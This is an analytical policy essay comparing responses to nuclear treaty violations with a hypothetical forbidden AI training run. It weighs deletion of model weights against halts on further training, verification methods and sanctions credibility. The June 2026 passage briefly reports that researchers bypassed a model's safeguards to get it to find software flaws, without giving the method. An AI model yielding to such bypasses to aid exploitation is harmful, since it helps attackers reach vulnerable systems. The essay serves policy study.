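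A freeze can also lead to a later rollback, as Lee intends with his three-stage plan. He thinks North Korea's weapons are now too advanced for disarmament all at once, according to The Korea Times' *President Lee plans to call for phased denuclearization of N. Korea* (2026). A halt did come before a reversal when the Soviet Union stopped building its radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1987 and agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. The radar violated a 1972 treaty on missile defences and is one of four cases of non-compliance in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. Washington had refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the violation continued. But the radar was unfinished and Soviet policy was changing quickly, so dismantling it was easier than giving up a working arsenal would be.

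### How a pause becomes permanent

Pressure on the violator tends to fade once the violation has stopped. Iklé expected world opinion to have little effect because "memory is so short", and he thought the injured state might not want to risk more promising policies over a completed violation. Roberts adds that a particular violator poses no danger to many treaty members. For example, Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's.

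Sanctions on North Korea have weakened as support for them has split. Yang Moo-jin, a South Korean professor quoted in Michigan Public's *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy* (2026), says that the old policy of demanding disarmament first was tenable only because China and Russia took part in the sanctions. Research groups and a multinational monitoring body now accuse both countries of breaking those sanctions, but both deny it.

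The coercer can also use too much of its relief to obtain the freeze. In the earlier model, the target lost 25 by freezing and would lose another 50 by rolling back afterwards. Suppose the coercer can offer rewards worth 80 and wants to obtain both steps without threats. If it gives 25 for the freeze, it has 55 left, which is enough for the rollback. If it gives 40, the remaining 40 is too little, and the target can keep both its stock and the reward for freezing. This is one reason to worry about large early rewards even when each reward seems worth giving by itself.

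Over time, other governments may also come to treat the gain as normal. North Korea has written its nuclear status into its constitution, and President Trump has repeatedly called it a "nuclear power". Michigan Public reports that last year's US National Security Strategy did not mention North Korea. The United States Studies Centre's *International efforts to end North Korea's nuclear weapons program have failed* notes that China's accounts of Xi Jinping's meeting with Kim in June 2026 left out denuclearisation, which had been a Chinese goal for decades. But 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025), written before that meeting, calls the meaning of such omissions unclear and points out that the American and South Korean governments still described denuclearisation as their goal.

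North Korea was not under a freeze while this happened. In June Kim said its capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates it has 60 warheads. Other governments can therefore get used to a violation while still demanding its reversal. A freeze may speed this up by making the remaining arsenal seem less urgent, but refusing a freeze does not prevent it.

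Work can also move to areas that a freeze does not cover. The 1972 American-Soviet interim agreement on strategic weapons, for example, froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Downs and colleagues point out that it let both sides add submarine-launched missiles and did little to stop either from improving its weapons. The Korea Herald similarly argues that Lee's proposed freeze would mainly protect the United States from intercontinental missiles that North Korea has yet to perfect, while South Korea would still face shorter-range ones.

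### An unfinished programme as a bargaining asset

A state can also use a partly developed programme to demand concessions. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) examines how states bargain with nuclear latency, the technical ability to build a bomb. In these cases the state with the programme, rather than its opponent, makes the demand and threatens to continue if it is refused. Japan linked its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa from American control, and Pakistan made restraint depend on American economic and military aid. A former spokesman for Iran's negotiators, quoted in *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018), said that after its secret nuclear work was exposed, Iran sought "maximum concessions" in return for cooperation.

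Volpe argues that a more advanced nuclear programme does not always give a state more bargaining power. The state has to convince others that it could build a bomb and that it will hold back if they make concessions. As the programme advances, the threat gets stronger, but the promise becomes harder to believe and more burdensome to make. He therefore places the best time to bargain just after a state learns to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and before it can quickly produce enough material for one bomb.

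A promise to cut back a nuclear programme becomes harder to keep as the programme advances. The other side demands deeper cuts and closer inspection from a state close to building a bomb. The programme also becomes harder to give up as the state trains specialists, builds plants that depend on one another and gains skills through practice. Scientists, officials and officers whose budgets or careers depend on the programme will resist trading it away. A freeze stops some of this growth but keeps many of those people in their jobs.

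Volpe places Italy in the 1960s, West Germany in 1969, Japan in 1972, North Korea in 1994 and Libya in 2003 in the favourable range. He treats Iran in 2013 as a harder case, in which a state with an advanced programme could still get a deal by accepting burdensome limits. These cases fit his theory, but they are a weak test of it because they are few and most involved the United States. The theory also depends on how convincing a state's promise was, which is hard to judge without knowing whether the other side accepted it. Several of the states were American allies that had not broken any agreement.

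If Volpe is right, the 40 in the calculation should include future concessions as well as military value. A freeze in the favourable range would preserve the programme at about the point where it is most useful for bargaining, and the violator could demand more concessions by threatening to resume. But waiting is risky for the coercer, because a more advanced programme is harder to reverse. The theory therefore supports freezing early and negotiating a reduction soon afterwards.

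### Terms that can keep a freeze temporary

An expiry date forces the two sides to decide whether to continue, but it causes problems if only one part of the deal expires. If only the freeze expires, the target can wait and then resume work, and if only the relief expires, the target has less reason to accept the deal. The 2013 interim deal with Iran avoided both problems by giving the halt and the relief the same six-month term. Negotiators can still renew such a deal repeatedly, so an expiry date works best when the next renewal requires a further reduction.

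By giving relief in instalments, the coercer avoids paying in full for a freeze that may not last. Volpe thinks that allies can trust each other enough to exchange a large payment for a promise, but that adversaries should take small steps and reward each one. The coercer can pay for each month of the freeze and save its largest reward for the reduction. But the target then has to trust the coercer to keep paying, and the coercer's legislature gets another chance to stop the money with each instalment.

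Removing the most dangerous stock early takes away part of the violator's gain while pressure is still high. If a small part of the stock accounts for half of the gain, removing it at the start cuts the necessary penalty from 50 to 30. It is usually most valuable to remove the material that the violator could turn into a weapon fastest. If what remains is too little for a bomb, the others have more time to detect and answer a breach. Removal also leaves the violator with less to bargain with. But removal is a rollback, so the coercer may have to ask for only a little of the stock or offer a lot in return.

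A written baseline makes it harder for the target to expand its programme without an obvious breach. It should record quantities, sites and equipment, and any related activities that could replace the frozen one. Inspectors would have to verify it. The two governments can also state in it that the freeze does not make the violation lawful, which would partly answer the complaint that a freeze legitimises the gain. Agreeing on eventual disarmament is harder, since North Korea rejects a freeze that is openly a first step towards it. The governments could record that they disagree about the final goal and still agree on what has to stop.

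Penalties are also more reliable when no government can block them alone. Before 1995, either party to a trade dispute could veto retaliation, and members authorised it only once. The World Trade Organization reversed this rule, so retaliation now goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that period without better enforcement. A freeze agreement could similarly restore sanctions after a breach unless the parties voted to keep the relief, as the 2015 Iran agreement did with UN sanctions. This would make a penalty more likely, but governments would still have to enforce the restored sanctions.

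## What could be stopped or undone after a forbidden AI training run?

After a forbidden training run, the violator could withdraw public access to the new model, and other states could check that it had. They would also probably notice another run of the same size. But they could not confirm that the violator had deleted every copy of the weights, and nobody could undo what its engineers had learned. No agreement limiting AI training is in force, so this violation is hypothetical and the rules come from a proposal.

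That proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10^22. It is much more detailed than short outlines such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

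Suppose a member state secretly uses 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the draft's unit of computing power) for a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, fifty times the limit. At the speeds the draft assumes, the run takes 58 days. The other members find out a month after it ends.

### Weights, methods and outputs

The run produces a file of model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection in about four and a half hours. The violator could wipe its servers in front of inspectors and still have a copy elsewhere, and storing that copy would take no chips and almost no power.

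Inspectors could look for signs of copying by reading access logs, counting storage drives and interviewing staff. These checks would make a hidden copy less likely but could not rule one out, so even a violator that did delete the model could not prove that it had earned its reward.

Deletion would also be easy to reverse. A state that kept its chips, data and code could repeat the run in another 58 days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a state that waited a year could reach the same capability on the same chips in about 19 days. A demand for deletion would therefore achieve little without a halt on training, just as a demand for a state's enriched uranium would achieve little if its centrifuges kept running.

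The engineers would remember which methods worked, and a second team that learned from them could skip many of the failed experiments. The draft would ban people from sharing or teaching prohibited research. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. This may be practical because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. These rules could slow the spread of a new method, but the violator's own team would still know it.

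In the month before anyone noticed, the violator could also have distilled the model, which means training other models to imitate its outputs. Deleting the original would leave those models with some of its abilities.

Other outputs can be used without any model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A list of flaws found by such a model stays dangerous until someone fixes the software, even if the model's weights are deleted.

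### Taking a model away from its users

Access is much easier to reverse, as the United States showed in June 2026. On June 9, the American AI company Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*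 (2026).

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government early access to future models and quicker reports of misuse. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after June 26, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

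Anthropic could restore the models within a day of the controls ending because it still had the weights. That made withdrawal a small concession compared with deletion, but it also limited what the order achieved. Anthropic and government testers kept working with the model and its safeguards during the suspension, and customers still had what the models had produced for them in the first three days.

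The case is a weaker guide to a dispute between states, because nobody had accused Anthropic of training the model illegally and the company was obeying its own government. In the invented case, the violator is a government, which could close the public service but keep using the model in its own ministries. Foreign governments could check whether the public service had closed by trying to use it, but they couldn't check for private use this way.

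Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the process arbitrary because the government had not set a threshold in advance for what made a model too dangerous to release. The government later drew up a framework for reviewing advanced models, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) notes that it had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear even which models were covered. Anthropic could find out what the government wanted over two weeks of talks, but a rival state would need the demand itself to state the conditions for ending the pressure.

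None of this works once a developer has published the weights. The developer then loses control of the model, although export controls can still help at certain chokepoints (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American framework excludes open models and relies on voluntary cooperation that Washington cannot expect from Chinese developers.

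The other members should therefore want to prevent publication most of all. A demand not to publish would be pure deterrence, and it would be worth making as soon as they discovered the violation, before any argument about deletion.

Even with published weights, serving a model to millions of people takes large data centres, which governments can find and regulate. Small-scale use is harder to control because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The two-terabyte model would not fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that 16 H100s have. But stored at one byte per weight, usually with little loss of quality, it would take up one terabyte and could run on such a cluster, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

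### What would a halt on the next run have to cover?

A ban on one more big run would leave the violator several other ways to improve the AI it already has. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* lists the weaknesses of any limit on computation. Developers can split up their work to stay under it, better algorithms make it less meaningful, and later training that uses little computation can change a model's abilities without crossing the limit.

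The most obvious of these is further training of the finished model. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit of 10^23 operations for this, mainly with older models in mind. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of the weights were public. In their draft, Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using those models and try only to prevent large modifications.

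The limit of 10^23 operations is only 0.2 per cent of the invented violator's original run, but it applies to each run separately. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 operations, which would catch a series of large runs. Smaller runs would need no approval, and a hundred of them could add up to 10^24 operations. After a violation, the other members would do better to demand that the violator stop training that model entirely.

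Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from ordinary use. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The draft counts this as training. But much of the computation can go into generating the attempts, which is the same work a chip does when answering a customer's questions. A halt would have to cover generating attempts as well as adjusting the weights.

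Preventing distillation would require a separate ban on training other models on the finished model's outputs. The draft requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above 10^22 operations, which gives inspectors a chance to find such outputs. Inspectors may still struggle to tell which model wrote a piece of text, and training a small imitation might take too little computation to require a report.

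A developer can also get better answers from a finished model without changing its weights, by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many attempts and choosing the best. Limits on training do not prevent this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to use. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control use as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive.

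In August 2025 they thought that using existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Models have become much more capable since then, so their case for policing training and leaving most use alone is weaker now, and it would be weaker still after a run fifty times over the limit. To have much effect, a halt would probably have to cap the number of chips running the new model.

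### Finding a run that breaks the halt

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks: checking that declared data centres are doing what their owners report, and checking that nobody has a hidden one.

Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. The table uses estimates by Scher and colleagues of how long a cluster would need to reach the 10^24 limit and which methods would help foreign governments find it. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

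| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Satellites, power monitoring, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | The same |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers; satellites help a little |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Sales records, whistleblowers |

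The easiest part of a halt to verify is a ban on another run of the original size. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 19 months to do 5 × 10^25 operations, which gives informers and intelligence agencies plenty of time to find it. But the same cluster could do 10^23 operations of further training in 28 hours, and 100 chips could do it in 12 days. A ban on improving the existing model is therefore much harder to verify.

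Sales records also have a large gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is ten times the number of chips in the hypothetical violation. Better algorithms would also make smaller clusters a concern for inspectors, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. It bans work on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, because they would help a violator avoid the large, power-hungry buildings that satellites can see.

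At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out what they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods:

- Security features inside each chip could keep a record of what it ran.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept the traffic, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could show roughly how much computation the site had done. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work and check that the total added up.

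The other three of Baker and colleagues' six verification layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. In 2025, however, only these three, which rely on people, were close to ready. Baker and colleagues expected that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. They also studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would include the forbidden run itself but not a day or two of further training.

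A simpler check is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model together had to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore restrict a data centre to connections fast enough to serve customers but too slow for training. Reinforcement learning weakens this check, because chips can generate attempts at a task without exchanging much data.

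If inspectors cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. This is the AI version of disablement. Inspectors can confirm it far more easily than a halt on training alone, because chips draw little power when idle and none when disconnected. But the target gives up more, because switching the chips off also stops everything else they were doing, including harmless work.

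### What the proposals would do about a violator

Under the draft treaty, a state that discovers a forbidden run must report it and, if it is still going, stop it. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres.

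The draft does not list deleting the finished model as a condition for ending Protective Actions. They must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activities have stopped, or once the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips or other "ASI-enabling assets". The draft's example of such an asset is chip-making equipment, though a broad reading might include weights. On a narrower reading, a state that finished its run, stored the weights and stopped would meet the conditions while keeping the model.

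The draft is also weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. They would be the Council's only initial members, and it decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own sites. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors, and has 24 hours to let them in. It couldn't hide 10,000 chips in that time while other members watched the roads, but it could use an ordinary fast connection to send the weights abroad five times.

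Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each member gather its own intelligence and act on credible evidence without waiting for the Council. They also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Such a switch would make a halt enforceable within minutes, but each government would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through such devices. This would reduce the danger of abuse but give a violator with a vote another chance to block a response.

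Baker and colleagues focus on detection rather than punishment, but they also discuss a violator that refuses to cooperate. Other states could presume that it had broken the substantive rule, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Either rule would help enforce a halt, because an honest state can open its data centres to show that it has stopped. It would help less with deletion, because a state can cooperate fully and still be unable to show that no copy exists.

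Their methods can also support rules about existing models. Their main example requires developers to test a powerful model and deal with any serious risks before deploying it widely. Inspectors could check compliance by examining what large data centres were running. After a violation, states could use the same approach to keep the new model out of large-scale use while they argued about its future.

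### Are weights like fissile material?

Although they are mostly different, model weights and enriched uranium are both made through a long, expensive process in large, specialised buildings. In both cases, the process is easier to observe than the product is to find, which is a reason to concentrate on stopping production.

| | Enriched uranium | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and enrichment | No, because copies are identical and unlimited | Yes, by type and serial number |
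| How does the holder get more? | Months of enrichment | Hours of copying | From a few specialised factories |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a bomb or reactor | No | No, but chips last only a few years |
| Can the holder give it up? | Yes, by exporting or diluting it | Only if nobody kept a copy | Yes, by surrendering or destroying it |

Iran could show in 2015 that it had sent 11 tonnes of uranium to Russia, and the shipment removed that material from Iran. Handing over a model's weights would give the recipient a copy, but the sender would still have them. Theft of weights, unlike theft of uranium, also leaves the original in place, so a state may not notice it. Even if the violator cooperated fully, it could not bring back the thief's copy.

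Weights do not decay, but they lose their advantage as other developers improve. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a run of 10^24 operations could match the violator's model after about three and a half years. A treaty that successfully restricted research would slow that fall. The better the other members kept to the rules, the longer the violator's model would stay ahead of theirs.

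Unlike uranium, weights also need chips to be of any use, and running a model for millions of users, or on thousands of research problems at once, takes a great many of them. Taking away the chips would therefore remove much of the weights' military and economic value without requiring a search for every copy.

Chips are the part of an AI programme that inspectors could treat most like uranium. The draft requires states to register the chips in every large cluster, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. It counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

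## Would a halt on the next training run be a more credible response?

After discovering a forbidden training run, the other members of an AI agreement could demand that the violator destroy the finished model, or they could leave the model alone and threaten sanctions if the violator starts another run. Threatening sanctions over the next run is probably more credible, provided that stopping it still matters to them and the violator has a new reason to believe the threat. This argument relies on the bargaining model, the nuclear cases and what inspectors could check.

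### The case for the halt

The invented state that secretly trained a model with fifty times the permitted computation can comply with a demand to halt its next run by doing nothing, if it has not already begun that run. Under Sechser's test, that makes the demand deterrent, so the coercer needs no deadline and can wait. A demand to destroy the model would be compellent, because the state would have to wipe its servers by some date, probably in front of foreign inspectors.

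Not starting a training run is also easier to disguise, because a government can say that it never planned one or that its engineers are still studying the model they have.

The biggest advantage of a halt is that the violator can show it has complied, whereas it could not show that it had deleted a model. A coercer that demanded deletion would risk either punishing a state that had complied or rewarding one that had not.

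All of this assumes that the violator is between runs. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says that outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months, and infers a gap of five to six months between two generations of OpenAI models. These rough figures imply that a leading developer has a large run in progress at least half the time. The coercer may therefore discover one violation when the next is already under way. The violator would then have to shut down a run it had already paid for, so the demand would be compellent after all.

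### Changing one number at a time

In the basic model, the coercer gains 30 and loses 25 by punishing a refusal to freeze. The target gives in if it rates the threat's credibility above 0.31. Each row below the base case changes one number.

| Case | Coercer's return | Coercer's cost | Credibility needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 | 25 | 0.31 |
| Finished model already carries most of the danger (V falls from 50 to 20) | 18 | 25 | 0.31 |
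| Finished model makes the next run more valuable (future gain rises from 20 to 60) | 30 | 25 | 0.81 |
| Target supplies vital chips or inputs (K rises from 25 to 35) | 30 | 35 | 0.31 |

If the finished model is already good enough to break into most of the world's important computer systems, stopping its successor is worth less to the coercer. The coercer then gains only 18 by punishing a refusal, so a target that knows punishment would cost the coercer 25 will not expect it. If the target knows only that the cost lies somewhere between 0 and 50, it will put the chance of punishment at 0.36, just above the 0.31 it needs to give in, so the halt might hold. The coercer should put most of its effort into limiting use of the finished model, above all by keeping the violator from publishing it.

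A finished model can also raise the value of the next run, because AI now does part of the work of AI research. The research organisation METR examined this effect at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

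If the next run is worth 60 to the violator, the violator loses 65 by complying and will do so only if it expects punishment with a probability of at least 0.81. In the basic model that probability was 0.6, so the violator would now refuse. The coercer could threaten a heavier punishment, but the harm would have to be about 108 instead of 80. A more powerful next model would probably also frighten the coercer more, which would make the original threat more credible. Its credibility would reach 0.81 if V rose from 50 to about 77. The danger to others would have to grow by about half while the violator's gain tripled, which seems plausible for a model with military uses.

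The last row describes a violator that can hurt the coercer back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the West depends on Taiwan alone for high-end AI chips and that a Chinese invasion would cut off the supply. A Western government would have to weigh that danger before imposing severe sanctions on China. If the United States were the violator, countries that buy their AI chips from American companies would face a similar problem.

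A coercer in this position can choose a narrower punishment that does less damage at home. If that returned K to 25, the target would again expect punishment with probability 0.6, and the halt would work as long as the harm from the punishment was at least 42. The coercer therefore has some room to narrow the punishment, unless the next run has also become more valuable.

### The same threat has just failed

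The agreement already banned the next run, just as it banned the one the violator has finished. The violator knew it might be punished for that run and went ahead. Repeating the threat may only remind it that it faced little punishment last time.

One reply is that a threat can fail against a large temptation and still work against a smaller one. Suppose the violator gained 40 from its first run, expected a 0.8 chance of detection, and faced a punishment of 80. It would have obeyed only if it thought the others would punish at least 63 per cent of the violations they detected. If it expected them to punish 50 per cent, cheating made sense. Halting the next run would mean giving up only 20, plus 5 in lost face for backing down. With the same punishment and chance of detection, the violator would halt if it thought the others would punish at least 39 per cent of detected violations, so its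 original estimate of 50 per cent would be enough.

But the violator will revise its estimate after seeing how the coercer responded to the first run. Suppose the violator first thought the coercer was equally likely to be firm, punishing 80 per cent of detected violations, or soft, punishing 20 per cent. If the coercer lets the first violation pass, the violator should think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the coercer is firm. Its estimate of the chance that the coercer will punish the next detected violation then drops from 50 per cent to 32 per cent, which is too low to stop the next run. If the coercer punishes the first violation, the estimate rises to 68 per cent.

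So forgiving the finished run and threatening the next one could easily fail. The coercer needs to punish the violator for the first run, even if it never asks for the model back, and keep enough punishment in reserve for the next. With an estimate of 68 per cent, it can use up to 34 of its 80 units on the first violation and still deter the second. That is less than the 50 needed to remove the gain from cheating, so an outside state might still conclude that one forbidden run was worth it.

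A new step by the coercer changes the violator's mind only if a bluffing coercer would be unlikely to take it. A sterner statement doesn't meet this condition, because a bluffing government can make one just as easily, but several other steps might.

- **Costs already imposed.** The coercer could pass its sanctions law now and suspend the heaviest measures while no run takes place. Most of the political fight would then be over before the next violation, so K would be lower when it mattered.
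- **Allies committed in advance.** If more countries join, the violator has fewer ways around the sanctions. Suppose this raises the chance that punishment works from 0.4 to 0.5. The coercer's return from punishing then rises from 30 to 35, just enough to cover the higher cost of sanctioning a vital supplier.
- **Better detection.** At a 0.4 chance of detection, the violator must expect punishment for 78 per cent of detected breaches before it will stop. At 0.8 the figure is 39 per cent, and at 0.95 it is 33 per cent. Improvements therefore matter most where detection is poor, as it is for further training on small clusters.

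Detection also has to be fast. In the invented case, the others learned of the run a month after it ended. If that happened again, they would face a second finished model and would be threatening sanctions over a third run. If they found the run in its first week, the violator could still stop and avoid the punishment. They may be better placed to catch a run early this time, because they have seen how the violator hid its chips.

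The coercer should also say when the sanctions for the first violation will end. Otherwise the violator may conclude, as Saddam Hussein did, that the sanctions will continue whatever it does.

### What is a six-month halt worth?

AI is improving quickly enough that six months could matter a lot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and the violator is moving as fast, a six-month halt would now prevent about as much progress as a year-long halt would have at the earlier rate. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which would make a six-month halt equivalent to one of about 8 to 18 months.

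METR also tracks time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The growth rate of these horizons is more reliable than their absolute lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

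Such benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, losing six months of progress would set the violator back less than METR's trend implies, so it would have less reason to refuse.

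Another measure is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI published to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss falls as much in six months as it did in about three and a half years at the older rate.

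That rate may not last. gw attributes the recent improvement to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying all its accumulated research at once. If gw is right, part of the improvement was catching up, and a halt in 2027 would prevent less.

### What would continue during the halt?

A halt on large pretraining runs would not have stopped most of OpenAI's earlier progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the improvement came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, with much of the gain coming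 from reinforcement learning. A coercer that demanded a halt only to pretraining would leave the violator free to improve its forbidden model in these ways.

Companies face a similar problem when they try to agree on limits for themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that under this plan each company would commit not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's argument, adds that companies held at a pretraining limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better ways to train.

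Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss would cover a better model even if the developer had used fewer operations to train it. But inspectors would have to test the model, and Mowshowitz notes that scores are hard to compare between developers that use different training data and split text into units differently. Foreign governments can count chips and measure a building's power use without seeing any model. A limit on computation is therefore probably more practical to enforce against a hostile state, as long as the demand also covers further training.

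Research during the halt would also let the violator recover some of the lost time. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the violator could repeat its 58-day run in about 33 days after a six-month halt, recovering 25 days of a roughly 180-day delay. Faster research would recover more. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that some better methods emerge only at larger scales of training. If so, methods might improve much more slowly while developers could not increase the size of their runs, and the halt would achieve more than estimated here. Davidson counts METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against this possibility.

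### Fast progress makes long halts harder to get

When progress is speeding up, the target loses more from each month of a freeze than from the month before. Suppose the next six months of AI progress are worth 20 to the violator, and each later half-year is worth twice the one before.

| Length of halt | Progress forgone | Cost with 5 in lost face | Credibility needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 25 | 0.31 |
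| 12 months | 60 | 65 | 0.81 |
| 18 months | 140 | 145 | Impossible |

A coercer facing this violator could get a six-month halt fairly easily, but a year only with a very convincing threat. Iran, by comparison, offered to stop enriching uranium for five years. Renewing a short halt would help somewhat. The violator would lose 45 from a second six months, so the threat would need a credibility of 0.56. It would lose 85 from a third, more than it would lose from the punishment. The coercer's reasons for punishing would grow over the same period, which could partly offset this.

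A six-month halt can still be useful if the coercer has a plan for the time. It could bring in inspectors, register chips, line up allies or work on safeguards. When the halt starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a halt that began shortly before that point would help the coercer far more than the same halt a year earlier, and the violator would resist it much harder.

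### Who keeps the lead?

A general halt would preserve the violator's lead over the states that obeyed. Six months of better methods would narrow its advantage in training computation only from fifty times to about twenty-nine, even if the other members shared every advance and the violator learned nothing. Meanwhile, the violator could use its model for weapons, cyberattacks or research.

The other members could refuse to stop until they had caught up. With 10,000 chips and similar methods, a member could match the violator's run in 58 days. That would quickly remove the violator's advantage, but it would also give several more governments a model that the agreement was supposed to prevent. For an agreement based on fear of any such model, whoever owns it, that harm would outweigh the benefit.

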